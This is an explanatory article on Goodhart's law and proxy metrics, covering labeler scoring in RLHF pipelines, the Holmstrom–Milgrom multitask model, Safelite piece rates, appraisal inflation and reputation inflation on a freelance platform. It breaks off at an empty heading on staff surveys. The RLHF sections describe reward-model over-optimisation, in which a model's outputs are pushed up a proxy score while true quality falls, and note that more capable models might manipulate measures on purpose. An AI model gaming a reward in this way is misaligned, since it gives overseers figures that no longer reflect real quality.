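# Goodhart's law and proxy metrics in human-in-the-loop machine learning pipelines

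## Goodhart's law and the people inside a machine learning pipeline

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody uses it to steer people or systems. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy, and other writers have since applied it to school exams, hospital targets and research assessment. It also applies to machine learning, partly because so much of machine learning depends on human work. In a human-in-the-loop pipeline, people label the training data, rate the system's output or approve its decisions. Companies pay labelers to produce labels, ratings and comparisons, while reviewers check, approve or override the output of a system already in use. Nobody can observe a person's judgement directly, so companies count things that are easier to see, such as how often one labeler's answers match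 another's or how many decisions a reviewer makes in an hour. They then tie pay or continued work to these counts.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, illustrates Goodhart's law with a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Learning is the target quantity, what the teacher cares about. The number of questions is the proxy metric, an easier number to collect that the teacher uses in place of learning. Students now ask questions to raise their count. This is gaming, which means raising a proxy metric by means that do not raise the target quantity. Manheim expects some of those questions to get in the way of the lesson, so that the count goes up while learning goes down. This can happen without any student lying. Radix UK's *Big data*, an article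 on targets, similarly describes front-line staff as learning "not necessarily how to fake it" but how to make the figures look better.

### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Each bank chose the definition of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. Economists had some grounds for trusting such relationships. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England paper reviewing the evidence, quotes an earlier conclusion that the equations describing them were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have led anyone to expect some decline. He found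 it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank's *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* identifies his conference paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and he is right to be modest about it. A series that a bank picks for its excellent past fit will usually fit somewhat worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice, because part of the excellent fit was luck. But people did react, and McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation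 that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets", so business moves into another kind of money when one is restricted.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion independently, and probably earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the social process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes put off recording complaints until they had solved them. In another, employment office staff rated by the number of cases they handled gave quick interviews that did little for job-seekers. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

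Goodhart's law and Campbell's law overlap but differ in emphasis. In Manheim's reading, Goodhart described a failure of inference, in which an economist estimates a relationship under one set of rules and the estimate no longer holds when the rules change. Campbell described people who see what an indicator rewards and exploit it. Campbell's law fits labelers and reviewers better, although both are often called Goodhart's law.

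The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audit in British universities. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, she was writing about examination performance. She drew on Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which says that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Neither version allows exceptions, whereas Goodhart, speaking in Sydney, described a tendency. The evidence supports the tendency. Campbell thought that some indicators, including the American cost-of-living index, held up fairly well, and he wanted researchers to study why.

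### Four ways a proxy fails

A proxy can diverge from its target quantity even when nobody is gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort proxy failures into four kinds, which is useful because the remedies differ.

Regressional failure happens because a proxy measures its target imprecisely. Selecting the highest scores also tends to select cases with large, favourable errors. For example, the tallest person is unlikely to be the best basketball player. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can adjust for the noise. The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect, while errors with a heavy enough tail can make the top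 scorers worse on the real goal as their scores rise.

Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a proxy outside the range in which anyone checked it. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds the gauge's limit, and after that its readings are too low.

In causal failure, someone changes the proxy directly but the target does not change, because the two were linked only through a third factor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case from language models. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, a system that selects for length will get longer answers that are no better.

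Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals who sees the measure and responds to it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In the first, the other party knows in advance which measure will be used and acts to serve its own goals. In the second, the person in charge creates the problem by offering a reward. They call this second case the cobra effect, after a story they describe as "supposed", in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to kill.

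The adversarial kind is the main concern with labelers and reviewers, and most of it is of the cobra type. The company sets a score and ties money or access to it, which gives people a new reason to care about it. The word "adversarial" is unfortunate, because a labeler who reads less carefully after finding that careful reading lowers his hourly earnings by a third bears nobody any ill will. His response can also set off the other three kinds of failure, for instance by pushing a score into a range where it no longer means what it used to.

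Research on models has sometimes been able to set aside adversarial effects, in which a measure is manipulated on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that its experiments were not expected to capture these effects because the models were too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose, and that its results might break down once models could. Researchers cannot make the same assumption about people, who have always been able to do this.

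### From instructions to a working system

Suppose a company wants a chat assistant to give good answers about household taxes. Someone at the company first writes instructions for labelers that define a good answer as correct, clear, polite, and no longer than necessary. These instructions already leave out part of what makes an answer good, because no one can foresee every question when writing them, and the labelers have to decide the remaining cases themselves.

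A labeler opens a task, reads a question and a model's two answers, and marks the better one. That mark is the label. To check the work, the company mixes in gold questions, which are tasks whose answer it already knows, and computes agreement scores, which measure how often labelers give the same answer. These checks produce a score for each labeler, which can determine whether the labeler gets more work.

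Several labelers may judge the same pair of answers. The company combines their judgments into one aggregated label, often by majority vote, and the dataset may keep no record of their disagreement. A pair that split five labelers three to two can then look the same in the dataset as a pair on which all five agreed.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to use such comparisons to change how a language model behaves. Training involves far more answers than people could read, so the company first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, and its training adjusts it until that number tends to be higher for the answer the labelers preferred. The company then trains the language model, which produces answers for the reward model to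 score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person has to look at individual answers during this stage, which makes the method affordable.

In a post from the GPT-3 period, OpenAI explained that people must check carefully to judge how helpful a response is or how accurate a claim is, so a reward model's predictions serve as a proxy objective that takes less human effort to measure. Moderate optimisation of such a proxy helps. For WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions, OpenAI tried a simpler method than reinforcement learning, drawing several answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Keeping the best of four was enough to significantly increase human preference for the system's answers. Optimising the proxy further eventually causes over-optimisation, where the true objective stops rising and begins to fall.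 In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning about as far as keeping the best of 60,000 answers would go before the true objective started to decline.

Once the assistant is in use, reviewers may read a sample of its answers, approve the ones on sensitive subjects and correct the bad ones. The company can use their corrections as labels for the next round of training.

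Some pipelines have no reward model. For example, the builders of a system that sorts X-rays can train it directly on radiologists' labels and judge it by how often it reproduces labels they held back for testing. The same logic applies, because the main metric still measures how well a machine predicts a label.

### Three proxies, one on top of another

The tax assistant's pipeline holds three proxies, and each one rests on the one before it.

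| Proxy | What it stands in for | What would reveal a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler's score | Careful judgement by the labeler | Reading the labeler's ordinary work, beyond the test items |
| The label | The answer that really is better | Having somebody competent redo the task slowly |
| The reward model's prediction | The label that people would give | Comparing predictions with fresh human labels |

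A manager usually sees the labeler's score and some figure for the reward model, either its accuracy at predicting labels or the rising reward during training. The manager can also look at the thousands of labels, but finding out whether they are right would require paying somebody to redo the labeling with more time and knowledge. Avoiding that expense was much of the reason for building the pipeline this way.

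The two visible numbers also share a weakness, because both use labels as their reference point. An agreement score compares labels with other labels, and the reward model's accuracy compares predictions with labels. Both numbers can therefore look excellent when the labels are consistently poor. Gold questions are a better check because somebody settled their answers beforehand, but they cover only the questions that person thought to include.

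OpenAI's post analyses how far one can optimize a reward model before the true objective suffers. It notes that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about, but sets that issue aside to keep the analysis simple. That is reasonable in mathematical work, but a company that pays labelers cannot set the issue aside so easily, because its own rules affect how good the labels are.

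Managers also have a stake in their own figures. Goodhart argues in *Goodhart's law* that governments that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may go easy on manipulation that helps them do so. The head of a labeling operation who has promised a client 95 per cent accuracy is in much the same position. Manheim describes a more innocent version, which management researchers call surrogation, in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as the goal.

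Suppose the labelers on the tax assistant are short of time and start marking the longer answer as better, because length is quick to judge and long answers look thorough. This is a shared error, meaning that many labelers make it in the same direction, so averaging their labels does not remove it. Agreement rises because they are all using the same simple rule. The reward model predicts the labels more accurately because labels based on length are easy to predict. The assistant's answers get longer, and the reward climbs throughout training. All of the manager's figures have improved, but people with tax questions are reading longer answers that are no more often right.

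## Why rewarding the measured part of a job weakens the rest

If the company pays the tax assistant's labelers for each comparison, they have a reason to finish more of them. Unless they work longer hours, they have to take the extra time from careful reading, which nobody measures. Economists call this the multitask problem. The management scholar Steven Kerr described it in a 1975 essay on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave it its standard mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

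Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. Earlier theory mostly treated a job as a single task, so the only drawback of paying for output was that it exposed workers to risk. That theory predicted far more use of bonuses than employers actually made. When a job has several parts, a bonus also affects how workers divide their attention among them. Their main example was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if every teacher was honest and rational.

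### One worker, two kinds of effort

A simplified version of their model has one worker and two activities. Call the measured activity a and the unmeasured care q. Working costs the worker

(a² + q²)/2 + γaq

The squares mean that each extra unit of an activity is harder than the last. The number γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the activities affect each other. When γ is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, as when both must be done in the same hour. When γ is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier.

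The company pays a bonus b for each unit of a and nothing for q. The worker still has a private motive for care, worth m per unit to her, which might be pride or a dislike of giving people bad tax advice. She chooses a and q to make ba + mq, minus the cost of working, as large as possible. She therefore increases each activity until one more unit costs her exactly what it brings in:

b = a + γq

m = q + γa

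Solving the two equations together gives

a = (b − γm)/(1 − γ²)

q = (m − γb)/(1 − γ²)

In the last line, the bonus has a minus sign whenever γ is positive, so raising the bonus lowers care. She cares about good tax advice as much as before (her private motive m is unchanged), but time spent on it now reduces her bonus.

Take γ = 0.5 and m = 1, and suppose the company really gains q + a/4, so a unit of care is worth four units of the measured activity.

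| Bonus b | Measured activity a | Care q | True value q + a/4 | Bonus paid (b × a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

The measured number rises from 0 to 2 while the true value halves, and the company pays more at every step. Past b = 2, care is already zero, so value rises again with a, but it returns to 1 only at b = 4, when the company pays 16.

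This result depends on how much the measured activity is worth. In the example, each extra unit of a displaces half a unit of care, so the bonus does harm because a unit of a is worth only a quarter of a unit of care. If it were worth three quarters, the same changes in effort would raise the value from 1 to 1.5. Arguments about bonuses often depend on how much the measured work is worth and how much other work it displaces. A company can rarely estimate either, because it would have to observe q.

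Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. In the notation of the example, with v for the worth of a unit of a relative to a unit of care, it becomes

b = (v − γ)/(1 + rσ²(1 − γ²))

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² the amount of random error in the measure. The formula applies when the worker does some of each activity. It also counts her effort as a cost, which the table does not, so it recommends smaller bonuses. Random error makes the denominator larger and the bonus smaller, but it cannot change the sign of v − γ. With v = 0.25 and γ = 0.5 the top line is negative, and no positive bonus is worth paying even if the count is perfectly accurate. A company that responds to a bad incentive by counting more precisely is working on the wrong half of the formula.

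Holmstrom and Milgrom take the argument furthest with the example of a home-remodelling contract. A homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but has no good measure of courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder can switch attention freely between the two, and that a job done with no attention to the unmeasured part is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality then shifts all of the builder's attention to it, so a fixed fee is best. That all-or-nothing result comes from an extreme assumption, and in the table care declines gradually.

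Their more important assumption is that people take some pleasure in working, up to a limit, so a builder on a fixed fee will do a reasonable amount of work without extra payment for each part of it. Without this assumption, the argument against the bonus fails. If m is zero in the example, the worker provides no care at any bonus, so there is no care to displace and every increase in b raises the true value. A bonus does the most damage where people were already doing good work without extra payment.

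### What else people do when a number counts

The model, as set out here, assumes that a worker responds to a bonus only by shifting effort between parts of the job. It leaves out that people also misreport their work, change the standard they apply, and take or leave the job.

Researchers can document a shift in effort when someone keeps recording the neglected part of the work. In 2002 the American agency that runs Medicare began publishing some of the quality measures its inspectors collected on nursing homes, and kept the others unpublished. *Multitasking at work*, an IZA World of Labor review of research on incentive pay, describes a study which found that the published measures improved while the unpublished ones deteriorated significantly. Publication caused the shift without any bonus attached. The study lacked the data to determine whether residents were worse off overall.

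Effort also moves back to the rest of the job when the incentive for the measured part weakens. An international law firm had paid its partners purely by the hours they billed to clients. It cut that commission and added a bonus for activities such as training junior lawyers, and the partners billed fewer hours and spent more time on other work. When physicians in Quebec moved from a fee for each service to a daily payment plus a smaller fee, they provided fewer services and spent longer on each. IZA World of Labor interprets the longer visits as better care, which is plausible, although minutes per visit is itself a proxy metric.

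Sometimes people change when they do the work. At a large software company, the commission rate rose with the value of the deals a salesperson had already closed that quarter. Sellers having a good quarter offered bigger discounts to close deals before it ended, and those having a bad one pushed deals into the next. Discounts exceeded 35 per cent at the start and end of a quarter and stayed below 30 per cent in the middle. This cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue, though every sale was real and its records could be accurate.

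Misreporting differs from neglecting unmeasured work because it makes the record false. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to state tests to improve her performance rating. They note that such a model can include manipulation as another activity that takes effort, in which case the best bonus balances the effort wasted on manipulation against the real work the bonus encourages. An audit can catch a teacher who leaks answers but would find nothing wrong with one who stopped teaching essay writing.

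Workers can change the standard they judge by without falsifying any record, and doing so need not save effort. A labeler scored on agreement with others can start choosing the answer she expects most people to pick instead of the one she thinks is correct. She may work just as long and believe that she is following the instructions. The model does not cover this case because it treats *a* as a quantity of work that anyone could count, whereas a label is a judgement. Managers who rate nearly all their staff as excellent are also shifting a standard, and much of the evidence on this habit comes from appraisal records.

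The model also treats the worker as fixed, but a payment scheme affects who wants the job and who keeps it. Suppose a second labeler has a weaker private motive for care, m = 0.5. At a bonus of 1.5 she provides no care, completes 1.5 units of the measured activity and earns 2.25. Her more careful colleague, with m = 1, completes 1.33 units and earns 2. A company that keeps its highest earners will keep the careless labeler, and average care will fall even if neither labeler changes how she works.

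### Where paying for output works

In the model, a higher bonus increases care if γ is negative, because the minus sign in the formula for care becomes a plus. With γ = −0.5 and m = 1, raising the bonus from 0.5 to 1 raises the measured activity from 1.33 to 2 and care from 1.67 to 2. This might describe a labeler who gets better at spotting mistakes as she sees more tax questions. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the case for rewarding teachers for test results is stronger if drilling basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking.

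Incentives also work when the measure covers nearly all of the job. The standard example is Safelite, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates of about $20 per unit of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used records on 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because the company introduced the change in stages, he could observe most of them under both systems.

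Installers fitted an average of 2.69 units a day on hourly wages and 3.23 on piece rates. After allowing for the month and year, Lazear put the gain at 36 per cent. Comparing each installer with himself gave a gain of about 20 per cent, and the rest came from changes in who worked at Safelite and the order in which it introduced piece rates. A given installer's pay rose by 9.6 per cent, so the company and the worker split the gain roughly in half.

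The published version, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), gives a larger figure, 44 per cent, and reports that profits also rose. *Edward Lazear* (2021), an appreciation of his work reposted on the blog Naked Capitalism, attributes about half of the increase to greater effort and half to the selection of workers. Most of the gap between 36 and 44 probably comes from conversion, because the earlier figure is a coefficient of 0.36 from a regression on the logarithm of output, which corresponds to a rise of about 43 per cent. The 0.20 for the same installer converts to about 22 per cent, or half of 44.

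The study was not a randomised experiment, and Lazear acknowledges that new managers, who arrived before the pay change, could have affected output in other ways. Comparing each installer's output before and after the change, and controlling for month and year, removes much of that worry but perhaps not all of it. It is still hard to doubt that output rose, because the gain was large and had grown a year into the plan.

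Changes in staff can also move a metric a lot, as they did at Safelite. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60 per cent after the switch, yet Lazear found virtually no change in individual installers' sick leave. People who took a lot of sick leave had left, and the company had hired people who took less. Turnover rose by about a fifth overall, while the most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the others.

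The effect on quality is less clear. IZA World of Labor reports that the standard of installation fell after the switch and that Safelite responded by making installers repair their defective work before taking new jobs. Lazear reports no fall but describes the same rule in more detail. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, the company knows who fitted it, and the installer must replace it in his own time and pay for the glass. In the model, the rule raises m because care now saves the installer money. If m rises from 1 to 2 while b stays at 2, the measured activity and care both equal 1.33, and the true value is 1.67, higher than anything in the table.

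Faults in a dataset are much harder to trace. A wrong label may never cause a failure that anyone notices, and after a majority vote it is no longer one person's error. Some payment rules for labelers use spot checks to recreate Safelite's arrangement. Lazear thought the case for piece rates was especially strong at Safelite, and wrote that his results "do not imply that all firms should switch".

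IZA World of Labor describes an experiment at five Chinese electronics manufacturers in which workers offered a productivity bonus produced more units but also more defects. Defects rose only among workers whose basic pay was a flat wage. The researchers speculated that workers already on piece rates were close to the most they could produce. If so, a small test of a new bonus could look harmless because the workers in it had little room to respond.

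Measuring more of the job is a natural remedy, but it has drawbacks too. A distributor of heating and plumbing products gave the branches in one of its British divisions a scorecard of 16 equally weighted measures, including customer and staff satisfaction. Sales rose relative to a similar division without a scorecard, but so did costs, and profits did not increase. Profits did increase in branches with experienced managers, who seem to have worked out how to act on so many measures at once.

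In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994), a reply to Kerr, Boettger and Greer argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. This can be sensible if the company pays modestly for the measured goal and its staff's own motives still support the unmeasured one, as in the middle rows of the table. It is risky if the company can't tell when those motives are no longer enough.

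Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should instead split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, even when the two are equally able, and offer strong incentives only for the first job. A labeling company could pay one group by the piece for drawing boxes around cars in photographs, where a second look settles most disputes, and pay another group a fixed wage to judge tax advice. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Comparing two answers cannot be split this way, because the labeler who marks the better one must also read them.

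## Ratings that rise while opinions do not: appraisals, online labour markets and staff surveys

Appraisal scores alone cannot show whether managers have relaxed their standards, because better staff would also earn higher scores. Researchers therefore collect a second opinion on the same kind of work when little or nothing depends on the answer. If the opinion that has consequences is higher, the work does not explain the difference.

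### Appraisals for pay and appraisals for research

In 1951 the personnel researchers Taylor and Wherry predicted that managers would rate staff more generously when the ratings were used for pay or promotion than when they were used for research or training. Later studies were about evenly split on whether they were right. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) pooled 22 of these studies, with a combined sample of 57,775, and included only those in which the researchers varied the purpose of the ratings.

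Ratings for pay, promotion and similar decisions averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher than ratings for research or development, a gap called the purpose effect. If research ratings follow a bell curve, an employee with the median research rating would score higher than about 63 per cent of those ratings if her manager rated her for pay instead.

The size of the estimate depends on how the studies are weighted and corrected. Jawahar and Williams gave all 22 studies equal weight because three of them supplied 92 per cent of the sample. This produced a raw average of 0.25, which they raised to allow for the unreliability of appraisal scores, using a reliability figure from earlier research because the studies reported their own inconsistently. Weighting by size gives a raw average of 0.40, or 0.31 without the largest study. The average is positive in every case, but Jawahar and Williams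 estimated that the effect could lie anywhere from −0.46 to 1.11 depending on the setting. Managers in some workplaces may therefore rate more harshly when pay is at stake. Earlier research had described managers who marked down good workers to punish them for being rebellious.

The gap was widest in the conditions closest to ordinary working life.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|
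| Workplaces / laboratories | 0.41 / 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations / student raters | 0.50 / 0.22 |
| Managers rating staff / staff rating managers | 0.40 / 0.09 |

Each row rests on a handful of studies (six for laboratories), and the rows probably overlap, since laboratory experiments often use students. Still, the pattern fits the idea that managers inflate scores because they have to go on working with the people they rate, a reason that students rating strangers on videotape don't have. The form of the scale might matter too. Psychologists designed forced-choice scales, on which the rater picks between descriptions, partly to prevent inflation. The gap was 0.18 on these scales and 0.34 on ordinary ones, but only three studies used forced-choice scales, and the difference could easily be chance.

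Ratings can rise without becoming less informative. If every manager added the same amount to every score, the ranking of staff would stay the same. Information is lost when scores bunch at the top of the scale, or when managers add more for people they like. The evidence that this happens is mixed. In one earlier analysis, job interviews had a correlation of 0.47 with ratings collected for research and 0.36 with ratings made for pay or promotion. An analysis of two mental ability tests found the reverse, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for pay or promotion ratings, although the second figure came from only 581 people and the paper attributes it to chance.

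Jawahar and Williams advised personnel researchers to collect fresh ratings for research only. They had less advice for companies, which need ratings to decide pay. A company could tell managers that the ratings were for research and then use them for pay, but they thought this would work at most once and could be dishonest. An online labour market later made a similar switch but announced it.

### Five stars in an online labour market

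*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) tracks freelancers' scores from 2007 to 2016 on an unnamed online labour market. Employers there hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a job ends, the employer can leave a written comment and score the freelancer from one to five on six aspects, including skills, quality of work and communication. The site combines the six scores into one public score that later employers see.

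The average rose from 3.74 stars to 4.85, and almost half of that rise came in 2007. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars rose from 33 per cent to 85 per cent in six years, while ratings of three stars or below fell from nearly 30 per cent of the total to almost none. Average scores also rose on the four other online marketplaces for which the researchers could get data, including a home-rental site and a rival labour market.

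Ratings may have risen because employers were happier. Poor freelancers may have left, the site may have become better at matching people to jobs, and employers may have learned to describe what they wanted. To check, the researchers needed another measure of employers' opinions.

From April 2013, the site also asked employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project, and told them that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see the answer. About 15 per cent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 per cent gave a public score of three stars or less over the same period.

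Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not rehire, 28.4 per cent publicly gave four stars or more, and 15.7 per cent gave a score at or close to five. Only 6.6 per cent of all replies were "definitely not". Another 8.3 per cent were "probably not", and about seven in ten of those employers gave four stars or more. Across both groups, roughly half of the employers gave four stars or more despite being unhappy in private. The opposite was rare, as more than 95 per cent of those who would definitely rehire gave a public score in the top band.

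In June 2014 the site replaced the private question with a score from 0 to 10, so both opinions could be tracked month by month. Until early 2015 the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose. Both changes were at most a few per cent of the starting level, and they cover less than a year. They are useful because the same employers gave both scores, so better freelancers or better matching should have moved the two in the same direction.

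### Separating better work from lower standards

Most of the rise in public scores happened long before the site began asking for private feedback, so Filippas and colleagues used written comments for the earlier years. They assumed that an employer who writes "unresponsive" means much the same thing in any year, and that comments are less subject to pressure than star ratings because the site does not average them or show them when employers first screen applicants.

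They trained a statistical model on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter of their data to predict how many stars went with a given wording at that time. They then ran it on comments from every later quarter to estimate the stars each comment would have earned under the old standard. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 in this period, while the predicted average rose only to 4.25. The predicted average rose because comments had become warmer, which they took as a sign of real improvement. They attributed the remaining 0.61 stars, or 67.7 per cent of the actual rise, to lower standards. A second model, trained on 10,555 comments from a later period, gave a share of 56.6 per cent.

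*Reputation Inflation* also uses a method without a predictive model. It matches 7,300 pairs of identical sentences in comments from 2008 and 2015 and compares the stars that went with them. The same sentence earned on average 0.11 stars more in 2015, about half of the 0.21-star rise between those years. In the 2020 draft, for example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

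Filippas and colleagues regard these shares as lower bounds. If employers also came to write "great" where they once wrote "good", the comments are inflated too, and the method counts that inflation as better work. The comments became more positive during the months when private scores fell, which is some evidence that this happened.

A different error would make both text methods overstate the fall in standards. A short comment such as "good job" conveys only part of what an employer thought. If work improved, employers who wrote "good job" in 2015 may have been more satisfied, on average, than those who wrote it in 2008, and they would have given more stars without lowering their standards. A model with incomplete information also tends to predict values close to its training average, so its predictions would reflect only part of a real improvement. The private scores avoid this error,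 so they are better evidence that standards fell at all, though they cannot show how far standards fell over the whole period.

The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an early draft, put the share of the rise due to lower standards at 35 to 45 per cent at least. The 2019 and 2020 drafts put it above half. The abstract of the version published in 2022 attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation and gives no percentage. The 2017 and 2019 drafts also differ on how many eligible employers left feedback (68 and 81.8 per cent respectively), so the researchers may have revised their sample as well as their method. Taken together, the versions suggest that between a third and two thirds of the rise came from lower standards, and that employers did become somewhat more satisfied.

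### Why employers stop giving bad scores

A bad score loses the freelancer future work, and giving one can also hurt the employer. The freelancer may complain, speak badly of the employer or refuse to work for them again, and the employer may feel guilty about harming somebody's living. In a survey by the site, 20 per cent of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Freelancers could not retaliate against a bad rating with one of their own, because the site revealed both sides' ratings at the same time.

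Filippas and colleagues put this into a model. Some freelancers are strong and some are weak, and strong ones do a larger share of their jobs well. After each job the employer gives a good or a bad score. The next employer sees the latest score, works out how likely the freelancer is to be strong, and pays accordingly. Let D be the pay that a freelancer loses by having a bad score instead of a good one. An employer always gives a good score for good work. After bad work, he gains a satisfaction h from telling the truth and feels a fraction c of the freelancer's loss. He gives a bad score only if

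h > cD

Employers differ in c. Let p be the share who would be candid about bad work, s the share of strong freelancers, d the difference between strong and weak freelancers in the share of jobs they do well, and k the share of all jobs that go badly. Then

D = s(1 − s)d² / (k(1 − pk))

The loss D depends on p, so each employer's choice depends on what the others do. The more employers are candid, the stronger the evidence a good score gives of good work, and the more a freelancer loses by not having one.

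Suppose half of the freelancers are strong and do 90 per cent of jobs well, while the other half are weak and do 50 per cent well, so that 30 per cent of all jobs go badly. Let a good job be worth 1, set h at 0.05, and spread c evenly between 0 and 1. If all employers start out candid, most soon find that honesty about bad work isn't worth it, and the market settles with about a third still candid.

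| | All employers candid | After the market settles |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that go badly | 30% | 30% |
| Jobs with a good score | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that a freelancer with a good score is strong | 64% | 54% |
| Chance that a freelancer with a bad score is strong | 17% | 17% |
| Pay lost through a bad score (D) | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The work is the same in both columns. A new employer who knew nothing about a freelancer would put the chance that she is strong at 50 per cent, so by the end he learns almost nothing from a good score. A bad score is as informative as before, but he sees one only a third as often. If every employer felt some of the freelancer's loss and cared little about honesty, bad scores would disappear.

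The researchers also argue informally, going beyond this model, that what counts as a bad score depends on the scores other people have. Four stars is a compliment when the average is 3.7 but a warning when most freelancers have five, so an employer who thinks the work was fine has to give five to say so. That pushes up the average, and 4.5 stars then starts to look bad too. If so, a given score hurts the freelancer more each year, which would explain why scores kept rising for a decade.

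The equations do not contain this process. They allow only two scores, so there is no middle score that could turn from good to bad, and the penalty for a bad score shrinks as inflation proceeds. Scores rise in the model because everybody starts out honest. The verbal argument seems more realistic, since scores on a scale with many steps can turn from good to bad one at a time, but the equations do not test it.

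Both versions of the argument predict little inflation where a bad score harms no particular person. Filippas and colleagues point out that product and film reviews have lower averages and a wider spread, and in some cases drift downwards. They also cite research on a travel site where guests left fewer bad reviews once hotels began replying to them, although the hotels had not improved. In labeling work, a person scoring a chatbot's answer has little reason to be lenient, but a labeler checking a colleague's work does, especially if the score affects the colleague's pay, which is one reason for a company to keep such checks private.

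### What happened when the site published the private scores

In March 2015 the site announced that it would use the private scores to calculate a new rating on each freelancer's public profile, so those scores would now affect freelancers' prospects. It updated the rating only after every five new scores, so a freelancer could not tell which employer had given which score unless all five gave the lowest or the highest score.

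Private scores began to rise at once, but the written comments hardly changed, which suggests that the work had not suddenly improved. The researchers predicted each private score from its comment alone. The gap between the actual and predicted scores widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale and kept growing by about 0.011 points a month. The average score had been roughly 9.1 before the change, so at that pace it would reach the maximum of 10 in about seven years.

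The immediate effect was small, about 8 per cent of a standard deviation. The seven-year projection assumes a straight line, but public scores on the same site rose fast at first and then levelled off. Employers also gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 in private, when the scores had no consequences. Even so, the timing is hard to dismiss as coincidence. Employers who feared only retaliation had no reason to change their scores, because freelancers still could not identify them. More likely, employers did not want to harm the freelancers. Some may also have doubted that the site would keep their scores hidden, which the data cannot rule out.

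Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to their consequences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes research by O'Connor and Cheema on 5,511 scores given by the three core judges over 20 seasons of the television show Dancing With the Stars. The judges' average scores rose season after season, and neither better dancing nor more experienced professional partners explained the rise. O'Connor suggests that people new to a rating task may be more critical than those who have done it for longer. Some of the employers on the labour market had presumably rated many freelancers, so practice may have contributed to the long rise in public scores. Practice does not explain why private scores from the same employers fell in the same months, or why those private scores began to rise in March 2015.

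The researchers considered remedies such as rewarding candid raters and publishing each rater's score distribution, as the review site Yelp does. An organisation can also limit the number of top scores. In the US Army, senior raters may give the top rating, "most qualified", to no more than half of the officers they assess. A quota prevents scores from clustering at the top, but it also forces a rater with an unusually good group to mark some of them down, and it is hard to apply to an employer who hires one freelancer at a time.

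### What staff say about their managers

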